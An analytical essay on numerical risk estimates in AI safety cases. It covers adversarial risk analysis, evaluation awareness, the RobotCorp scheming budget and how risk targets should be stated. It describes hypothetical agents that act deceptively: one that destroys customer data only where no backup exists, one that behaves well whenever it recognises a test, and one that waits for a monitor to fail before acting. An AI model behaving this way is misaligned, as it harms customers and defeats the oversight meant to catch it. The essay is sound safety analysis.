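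An analyst solves such a model backwards. For each combination of defence and attack, the analyst works out the defender's best response after the attack and the expected damage that remains. The analyst then finds the attack that the attacker would prefer under each defence, and finally chooses the defence that leaves the defender best off.

The two-target example shows how this works if the attacker can see the defences, has done no research and wants to kill as many people as possible. The death figures already account for the response after the attack.

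| Defence | Expected deaths from A | Expected deaths from B | Attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A heavily | 30,000 | 600,000 | B |
| B heavily | 300,000 | 60,000 | A |
| Both lightly | 60,000 | 120,000 | B |

The defender should split the defence between A and B. The attacker chooses A with probability 1 if the defender protects B heavily and with probability 0 otherwise, so no expert could have given a single correct probability at the start.

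This approach doesn't require predicting what terrorists will do. According to the National Academies, it evaluates hypothetical attacks and produces a conservative estimate of risk. For an AI agent, it could show how much damage a hostile agent could do despite the safeguards. It would not show how likely the agent is to be hostile, so it can't provide a failure rate. The quality of the result also depends on the inputs, and the demonstration in *Intelligent adversary risk analysis* uses notional data.

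Game theory also derives choices from goals, but it usually assumes that each side knows the other's goals and beliefs. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, consider this unrealistic for terrorism, where both sides try to conceal information. Their method, adversarial risk analysis, takes the defender's point of view and assumes that the attacker does whatever best serves his goals given his beliefs. The defender expresses uncertainty about those goals and beliefs as probability distributions. A computer repeatedly draws a set of goals and beliefs from the distributions and works out which attack an attacker who had them would choose. The defender's probability for an attack is the share of draws in which the attacker chooses it.

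In their example, the defender is deciding whether to put undercover marshals on all US flights. The defender has a credence of 0.8 that the threat comes from one class of terrorist and 0.2 that it comes from another. Over 10,000 draws, terrorists of the first class tried to hijack a plane in 84% of cases and those of the second in 39%. The overall probability of an attempt is therefore

0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.75.

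To predict the attacker's choice, the defender needs to consider what the attacker expects the defender to do, which may depend on what the attacker thinks the defender expects of him, and so on without end. Rios and Rios Insua stop when the defender has no more information to add, use a deliberately uninformative distribution there, and check whether the result is sensitive to it. In the example, they reach this point at the probability that the first class of terrorist thinks the defender gives to an attack, and they treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

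Choosing a defence doesn't require a precise probability. Given the defender's stated values, marshals are worth having if the probability of an attempted hijacking is above about 31%, so the 75% estimate could be far too high without changing the decision. A one-in-a-million claim about an AI model has much less room for error. If the true probability is one in a thousand, the claim is wrong by a factor of a thousand, and more draws from the same distributions would not reveal the error.

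The method also supports part of each side's case. The probability comes from a model of the adversary's decision, as the committee wanted, but it is still a probability, conditional on what the defender knows, as Ezell and colleagues said. Levine (2012) similarly derives attack probabilities from uncertainty about how an adversary trades off one goal against another, and describes them as suitable inputs for PRA.

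### How far the analogy holds for a frozen model

A frozen policy can't adapt to an estimate it never sees, such as a figure in a private safety case. Its weights also don't change after it causes harm on one task. The committee expected the probabilities of terrorists' choices to change after an attack, but with a frozen model only the inputs can change, for instance when the operator restricts the agent's access.

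Assessors can also run copies of a model in situations of their choice, which nobody can do with a terrorist group. They can measure how often the model does harm in a given situation instead of asking experts. Terrorists usually choose after seeing the defences, but the tester of a frozen model can move last, by studying its behaviour and then designing new tests. The tester loses this advantage if the developer trains the model further, because the result is a new policy that may have learned to behave well only on inputs that look like the old tests.

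In the example with two attacks, however, the attacker followed one rule throughout, and his actions depended on what he could find out. The example didn't require him to see an estimate or change his goals. A fixed policy can follow such a rule too. Suppose a coding agent deliberately destroys a customer's records if, and only if, it has confirmed that there is no backup. If every test environment has a backup, the agent never does harm in the tests. If one real customer in ten has no backup, and the agent always checks, it destroys the records of one customer in ten. The agent's weights are the same in both settings, but it finds different facts.

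Evidence that a task is a test can have the same effect. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model can behave well whenever it recognises a test without learning anything about the particular tester or changing its weights. It only needs a policy that responds differently to inputs that look like tests and inputs that look like real use.

This requires some difference between test and real inputs. If a test input is identical to a real one, a fixed policy has the same q(x) for both. A developer could therefore replay real tasks to a copy of the model. For an agent, this works exactly only while the copy takes the same actions as the original. Once the copy acts differently, the tester has to simulate the results, and the simulation may look artificial.

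### Clean tests from a model that recognises tests

Without test recognition, 1,000 clean tests reduced an assessor's credence that a coding agent was harmful from 5% to about two in a million. A harmful agent was one that deliberately destroyed data on 1% of tasks. Now suppose that half of the harmful types recognise every test and behave well in all of them, but still do harm on 1% of real tasks. The assessor starts with a credence of 2.5% in each harmful type and 95% in the harmless one. After 1,000 clean tests, the credence that the agent is harmful is

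(0.025 + 0.025 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) / (0.025 + 0.025 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ + 0.95) ≈ 0.026.

The credence is about 2.6%, more than 10,000 times higher than before. The tests have almost ruled out harmful agents that don't recognise tests, but they provide no evidence against harmful agents that do. A million clean tests would also leave the credence at about 2.6%. The probability of harm on the next real task would be about 0.026 × 0.01, or 260 in a million.

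To lower the credence to one in a million with tests of this kind, the assessor would need to believe that fewer than about one in 50,000 harmful agents recognise the tests. The tests can't support that belief, since a harmful agent that recognises them and behaves well produces the same results as a harmless one.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. The rate may be different for newer models. It also doesn't directly give the share of harmful agents that would pass a test by recognising it, because a model can recognise a test and still behave as it would in real use. And any count based on a model's written reasoning misses recognition that the model doesn't write down.

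Even if the recognition rate were measured perfectly, a large uncertainty would remain, because the rate's effect depends on how recognition is distributed among harmful agents. The next table compares two possibilities for the coding agent. In the middle column, some harmful agents recognise every test and the rest recognise none. In the last column, every harmful agent recognises the same share of tests, chosen at random, and behaves well in the tests it recognises.

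| Share recognised | Credence in harm if that share of harmful agents recognises every test | Credence in harm if every harmful agent recognises that share of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0002% | 0.0002% |
| 20.6% | 1.1% | 0.002% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% |

At 20.6%, the two credences differ by a factor of about 600. Random recognition weakens the tests only slightly at that level, because a harmful agent would still fail to recognise most of them and would almost certainly destroy data in at least one of those. If the same agent recognises every test, the tests cannot catch it.

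Recognition could also be concentrated on the tests that matter most. Suppose the harmful agent destroys data only in one kind of situation, which makes up 1% of its tasks, and always recognises a tester's version of that situation. It recognises only 1% of all the tests, but a thousand clean results still leave the assessor's credence at 5%. The average rate of evaluation awareness across a varied set of tests could therefore look reassuringly low even when the tests provide no evidence about deliberate harm.

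Real use can provide the evidence that these tests can't. Suppose the assessor has a credence of 2.6% that the agent is harmful and then watches it complete 1,000 real tasks without doing any harm. If the monitoring catches every harmful act and doesn't change the agent's behavior, the credence falls to about one in a million. But before those tasks began, there was a 2.6% probability that the agent would destroy a customer's data during them. A developer might accept that risk if the customer had backups, but could not use this method for a harm that must never happen.

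## Whether numerical risk targets fit a goal-directed policy

Engineers often set a limit on a harm before looking for evidence that a system stays below it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) tries this approach with an AI agent that might do harm on purpose. Its trial safety case, from August 2026, concerns RobotCorp, an imaginary company that wants to use a coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write software for its robots, which work alongside people in places such as car factories.

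The main claim is that the agent has a probability below one in 10,000 of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death or more than one casualty. The team divides the one in 10,000 as follows:

| Source of harm | Upper limit over three months |
|---|---|
| Human malice | one in 20,000 |
| Mistakes by the agent | one in 40,000 |
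| Scheming by the agent | one in 40,000 |
| All sources | one in 10,000 |

Scheming here means intentionally and covertly pursuing an objective that conflicts with RobotCorp's intentions, so the limit of one in 40,000 for scheming applies to harm from deliberate choices.

### A budget for deliberate harm

These figures are a budget. The team assigned half the total to malice and split the rest equally between mistakes and scheming. A budget is a reasonable place to start, but someone still has to show that each source of harm stays within its share. The team lists the lack of a derivation or confidence assessment for the one in 10,000 among the case's open weaknesses, and notes elsewhere that the one in 40,000 needs more justification. The case only supports a decision about whether RobotCorp should pay for further safety work, and the team doesn't claim that the agent is ready for use.

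The team could start deriving the target from what the company stands to lose. A one-in-10,000 chance of losing $10 million costs $1,000 on average, which RobotCorp might accept in return for three months of faster programming. But the definition of unacceptable harm has no upper limit, so the same target also allows a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $1 billion, which costs $100,000 on average. To justify the target, the team would have to estimate how far losses could exceed $10 million and decide how to weigh deaths against money.

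Dividing up the budget is also harder when the agent has goals. The team assigns every harmful scenario to one source, according to its main cause, so that it can add up the shares. Adding is safe even if the events are related, because the probability that at least one happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. But when the agent has goals, blocking one source of harm can increase the risk from another. Suppose RobotCorp splits the one in 40,000 equally between sabotage of the robots' code and direct attacks on its own systems, such as its finance software. If these were random faults, making sabotage of the code impossible would reduce the total to one in 80,000. A scheming agent that can't sabotage the code may attack the finance software instead, so the total could stay at one in 40,000.

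The draft doesn't yet split the risk this way. The team allots the whole one in 40,000 to sabotage of the code, which leaves nothing for attacks on company systems, and requires only that the risk from those attacks be "acceptable". Readers can spot this by simple arithmetic, which is one advantage of stating risks as numbers.

### Can scheme, will scheme, causes harm

Two years earlier, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, had divided the probability of harm from scheming into three factors:

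P(harm) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, given that it can) × P(harm, given that it will scheme).

For example, one in 40,000 could be 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.005. The formula covers a system's whole lifecycle, including training and use inside the developer's company.

Whether a fixed policy can scheme is a fact about that policy, so the 0.5 is a credence. Whether it will scheme depends on its dispositions and the situations it meets, so the 0.01 combines a credence with the frequency of certain inputs. The 0.005 can include sampling randomness as well as doubt about the company's protections. The formula is therefore useful for identifying what an assessor needs to find out, but it doesn't separate these kinds of uncertainty.

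Balesni and colleagues used it only to organise their reasoning. They didn't think a safety case needed to produce a number, and they expected numbers from the methods of the time to be miscalibrated. They also considered the science of alignment arguments "too nascent" for a safety case to rest on. An assessor who agrees must replace the 0.01 with 1, which raises the product from one in 40,000 to one in 400.

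The RobotCorp team likewise assumes that its agent is misaligned and says little about the agent's motives. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" while it trains and tests models, but that alignment becomes more important to its safeguards once models have broader access.

### What the one in 40,000 could refer to

Suppose RobotCorp's agent carries out 100,000 tasks in three months, and any scheming leads to unacceptable harm. The one in 40,000 figure could then describe randomness in sampling, variation in the inputs or the assessor's uncertainty.

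If the target describes sampling randomness, the agent has a small chance of scheming on each task, averaging one in four billion. By the rule for failure-free tests, 95% confidence that the average is no higher would take about 12 billion tasks without scheming. This reading also fits scheming poorly, because Balesni and colleagues describe scheming as coordinated planning over several steps, which takes more than one unlikely token. Sampling would matter mainly if a rare thought could lead the agent to adopt a plan and stick to it.

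If the number describes the inputs, the agent always schemes when it encounters a certain reason to scheme, and about one three-month period in 40,000 contains that reason. Direct evidence for this would be 120,000 periods without scheming, or 30,000 years at a single company. Many companies could collect this evidence faster, but the periods would not be independent if one news story could give every copy of the agent the same reason to scheme.

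The one in 40,000 figure requires much less evidence if it is a credence. If an assessor starts with a 5% credence that the agent is a schemer, and thinks a schemer would give itself away in 1% of tests, about 760 clean tests would lower that credence to one in 40,000. But no number of clean tests would be enough if more than about one schemer in 2,100 recognised every test and behaved well. The RobotCorp team lists test recognition as a serious open weakness in the part of its case that relies on the agent's lack of ability. Scheming is covert by definition, so an assessor has particular reason to doubt that a schemer would give itself away.

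The right reading of a numerical risk target depends partly on what kind of schemer the assessor has in mind. Balesni and colleagues worry most about models whose goals stay the same across interactions, probably because training has encoded them in the weights. For such a model, the main uncertainty is whether it has the goal at all, which calls for a credence. They expect scheming that is less consistent to stay within particular deployments. For that kind of scheming, the frequency of the relevant inputs matters more.

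RobotCorp's team assumes that the agent is misaligned, so the team's figure of one in 40,000 has to express confidence that something will stop an agent that is trying to do harm, rather than a credence about the agent's motives. If the company's protections have a gap, an agent that spends three months looking for it may well find it. The number is then mostly a credence that such a gap exists, so multiplying a chance per attempt by the number of attempts would be misleading.

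### Actions, tasks, months and models

A limit of one in 40,000 means very different things depending on its unit. The next table assumes that each of the agent's 100,000 tasks involves 50 actions. Every row except the last also assumes that the risk is constant and independent from one unit to the next. The last row makes no assumption about when the harm happens.

| A limit of one in 40,000 per | Highest probability of harm in three months |
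|---|---|
| action | almost 100% |
| task | 92% |
| three months | 0.0025% |
| year | 0.0006% |
| model, over its whole period of service | 0.0025% |

Measuring risk per action or per task suits accidental errors better than deliberate plans. An agent could sabotage a robot through five changes to its code, each harmless without the other four. Someone who checked each action separately would find nothing wrong, and neither would someone who checked each task separately if the changes were spread across five tasks. The unit of measurement therefore has to be at least as long as the longest plan the assessor is worried about.

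Three months is long enough for many plans, but the team counts harm over the whole life of the robots whose software the agent helped write. If the robots last ten years, RobotCorp can't tell after three months without harm whether its claim was true.

The claim also covers updates to the agent, though an updated agent must pass its checks again before it can add code to the product. With two updates, the claim applies to three fixed policies in turn. If the assessor's doubts about them are unrelated, each policy can have only about a third of the risk budget, or one in 120,000. If all three would have the same motive, the updates add little risk.

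A target for one company may also be too lenient for a model that many companies use. If 40,000 companies used the same model and each just met the one-in-40,000 target, an average of one company would suffer unacceptable harm every three months. If the risks all depend on one hidden disposition, that average could reflect a one-in-40,000 probability that all 40,000 companies suffer harm at once. Each company's safety case could look the same in both situations, so the model's developer or a regulator would have to set a separate target for the model as a whole.

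### Reasons to state a number

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) argues that numbers let decision-makers set enforceable thresholds and compare AI with better-understood risks. Numbers also help experts find out where they disagree, and mistakes become easier to notice. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and annual figures show no increase, its makers have reason to review it, whereas a prediction of "significant" damage is much harder to refute.

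Their example of a threshold comes from the US Federal Aviation Administration, which requires failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to happen less than once per billion flight hours. Three months is about 2,190 hours, so RobotCorp's one in 10,000 corresponds to one unacceptable harm in about 22 million hours, which is about 46 times more lenient. If only working hours count and the agent works 500 hours in those three months, RobotCorp's target is 200 times more lenient. The two limits also cover different harms, since RobotCorp's includes financial losses as well as deaths.

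Murray and colleagues estimate a risk by dividing it into how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events, how likely it is to succeed and how much harm it does. Experts estimate these quantities for AI systems of different abilities, using benchmark tasks as a guide, and give a range for each estimate. They might estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware with a system that can solve a given coding task but nothing harder. A computer then repeatedly draws values from these ranges to get a distribution for the total risk. The randomness in this simulation represents the experts' uncertainty, not variation from one run of events to the next, so the resulting probabilities are credences.

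In one check, Murray and colleagues secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities that a cybersecurity expert was due to review, along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the check involved only one person, in a field with many past attacks to learn from. Murray and colleagues also intend their method to cover loss of control, and acknowledge that those scenarios have no baseline without AI. They also expect to underestimate risks in which rare events cause most of the harm.

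They also mention that their calculation ignores the possibility that more attackers will try when an attack is more likely to succeed. Suppose defences are equally likely to be strong, with one attempt and a 10% chance of success, or weak, with nine attempts and a 50% chance each. Multiplying the average number of attempts by the average chance of success gives 5 × 0.3, or 1.5 successful attacks. The correct average is (0.1 + 4.5)/2, or 2.3. An AI agent that schemes only when it expects to succeed would cause the same kind of underestimate.

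### Confidence in the number

A safety case can contain a probability and still leave readers unsure how far to trust it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a weather forecast. Suppose a forecaster predicts a sunny day, and past records show that such forecasts are right 95% of the time. The 95% describes how reliable the forecasting is, and it is separate from the forecast, even if the forecast is itself a probability.

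They tried to calculate this confidence for a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks, which had seven components that all had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed to be about 99.3% confident in each component. They conjecture that this would be very hard, especially for judgements about the future, and expect a complete safety case to be harder still. They add that using several different arguments for the same claim might make the task easier.

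By the same arithmetic, keeping the total doubt in an argument with seven such components below RobotCorp's limit of one in 40,000 would require the doubt about each component to average less than one in 280,000. The missing confidence assessment matters because even 95% confidence that the probability of harm is below one in 40,000 would leave 5% doubt. By the worst-case method of Bishop and colleagues, the overall probability could then be as high as about 5%, or 2,000 times the limit.

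Barrett and colleagues found that trying to quantify confidence could improve a safety case even though the numbers were hard to obtain. They also noted that standards for cars and aircraft specify how much assurance work a given level of risk requires. No such standard existed for the most capable AI models in 2025, so developers had to decide for themselves how much assurance work was enough.

Lohn's objection that a single number can hide ignorance applies even when part of the evidence is a measurement. He mentions evidence that AI models randomly maintain deceptive behaviour 85% of the time, a frequency that researchers could measure more precisely with more runs. But experts may still not know when a model would start to deceive, or how society would respond.

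The arguments for and against numerical risk targets apply better to some numbers than to others. A measured rate of harm in a specified kind of situation is worth reporting. A figure as low as one in 40,000 for scheming depends on many judgements that nobody has checked at probabilities that low, so it makes a poor pass mark on its own.

### Stating the credence and the rate separately

One alternative is to state both a credence that the agent schemes and a rate of harm if it does. Very different pairs can give the same overall probability, as in these two invented cases.

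| | Agent probably harmless, schemer easily stopped | Agent almost certainly harmless, schemer hard to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that the agent schemes | 1% | 0.01% |
| Probability of harm in three months if it does | one in 400 | one in four |
| Overall probability in three months | one in 40,000 | one in 40,000 |
| Overall probability in five years | about one in 2,000 | about one in 10,000 |
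| Probability in the next three months once someone finds that it schemes | one in 400 | one in four |

The five-year figures assume a fixed policy and a constant quarterly rate for a schemer. They differ by a factor of five because the credence caps the total, as it does with possibly perfect software. A developer that publishes only the one-in-40,000 figure conceals this difference and how urgently it would have to act if it caught the agent scheming.

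Readers can also substitute their own credence without redoing the rest of the analysis. Someone who thinks there is a 20% probability that the agent schemes would multiply 20% by one in 400 and get one in 2,000. The RobotCorp team makes the most cautious choice by assuming that its agent is misaligned, which sets the credence to 1.

The conditional rate is still hard to estimate for an agent that can choose when to act. If it waits until a safety engineer is on holiday or a monitor breaks down, its rate of harm is almost zero for months and then jumps. An average of one in 400 from ordinary weeks would greatly underestimate the risk. The developer would have to estimate how well the protections work at their weakest, since that is when the agent would act.

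### A range of probabilities and its worst value

An assessor who can't justify one credence could give a range. Lohn recommends two numbers, Belief and Plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it, and the gap between them represents ignorance. In his example, a die is known to have a star on one side and nothing on two others, and the remaining three sides are unknown. The Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, and the Plausibility is 4/6, because the three unknown sides might all have stars.

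Lohn also shows how to allow for doubt about an expert. Suppose an expert is 20% certain of a catastrophe and 80% certain that there won't be one, but an analyst considers the expert only 30% reliable. The analyst multiplies both figures by 0.3, which gives 6% and 24%, and counts the remaining 70% as ignorance. Belief in the catastrophe is 6%, and its Plausibility is 76%.

For RobotCorp, if an expert puts the probability of harm from scheming at one in 40,000, claims no ignorance and is 99% reliable, this method gives a Plausibility of harm of about 1%, 400 times the expert's estimate. Small doubts about the expert's reliability affect the result far more than whether the estimate is one in 40,000 or one in a million.

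A company can then base its decision on the worst probability in the range, as Brown and Cox do with uncertainty sets. Suppose the only possible harm is a loss of exactly $10 million, and its probability over three months is between one in a million and one in 1,000. The expected loss is then between $10 and $10,000. If the agent saves the company $20,000, using it makes sense at every probability in the range, so the company doesn't need a more precise figure. If the agent saves $5,000, the company would not use it under the worst-case rule, though better evidence about the top of the range could change the decision.

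Using a range of probabilities makes ignorance explicit, but the whole decision may depend on the top of the range, which needs as much justification as a single number would. An assessor who can't rule out any probability has to set the top at 100%. The rule then forbids every use that could cause serious harm, including uses that are almost certainly safe. Ranges also make large risk models harder to build. Murray and colleagues considered methods that use ranges and agreed that they represent ignorance clearly, but noted that the calculations can be demanding and chose ordinary probabilities.

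### All inputs of a stated kind

A developer could also avoid relying on an input distribution by claiming that the agent doesn't cause a certain harm on any input of a stated kind. According to Barrett and colleagues' account of the RobotCorp trial, Google DeepMind similarly claimed that scheming by Gemini 2.5 could not lead to severe harm in any of Google's internal deployments.

Such a claim suits a goal-directed policy because it doesn't depend on how often the agent has a reason to do harm. If the probability of harm is below one in four billion on every input of the stated kind, 100,000 tasks carry a total risk below one in 40,000. This holds even if an enemy chooses all the tasks or every task contains news of the agent's replacement. The stated probability usually can't be zero, since ordinary sampling gives almost every output some probability.

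A single counterexample refutes the claim that no input will lead the agent to cause a given harm. Testing can prove the claim only if the tester can run every possible input. An agent whose input consists of 20 yes-or-no settings has about a million possible inputs, so a tester could run them all. If the input includes even a short passage of free text, there are far too many to run. The developer then needs a mathematical proof, or an argument that the agent lacks some ability that the harm requires.

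How the developer defines the kind of input also matters a lot. An operator can enforce "all tasks in which the agent can read files but not change them", so it is a better definition than "all tasks that give the agent no reason to scheme", which would be useless because nobody can list the reasons.

Even a claim about all deployments of one kind may be too narrow for a customer. Google DeepMind's claim applied only within its own company, where it could make assumptions about oversight. Reviewers also took "severe harm" to mean losses above $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's threshold. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers publish the conditions under which a safety claim about a model holds, as suppliers of safety components for cars and railways already do. RobotCorp could then check whether its own use met those conditions.

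### Verbal grades

Developers can also describe a risk in words. Anthropic graded the risk from Claude Opus 5 as "very low" and from Claude Opus 5.5 as "low". These grades don't imply more precision than the evidence allows. If both cover the same harms and uses, they also show that the risk has risen.

But nobody can calculate with grades like "very low". If 40,000 companies each face a "very low" risk from the same model, they can't tell whether the total risk is low or high. A company can't divide a "low" risk between mistakes and scheming and check that the parts add up to no more than "low". It is also hard to say what evidence would prove a grade wrong, since "very low" is consistent with a million harmless tasks and might also be consistent with one serious incident.

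One solution is to define each word as a range. Murray and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) that grades likelihood in bands with stated odds and combines these bands with levels of severity. If a developer defined "very low" as between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 a year, and "low" as between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, readers could add up the upper ends of the ranges. They would still learn little from a change of grade, because a move from "very low" to "low" could mean anything from almost no change to a hundredfold increase.

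OpenAI says it reviews a model before each new stage of development and use, and judges whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access. In its September 2026 training guidelines, quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, it calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

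The same guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block further progress. A developer can count how often a model recognises a test. If the limit were 5%, a model that recognised 200 of 1,000 tests would fail. A model that recognised only 20 would pass, but the developer would still need a separate argument that it was unlikely to scheme.
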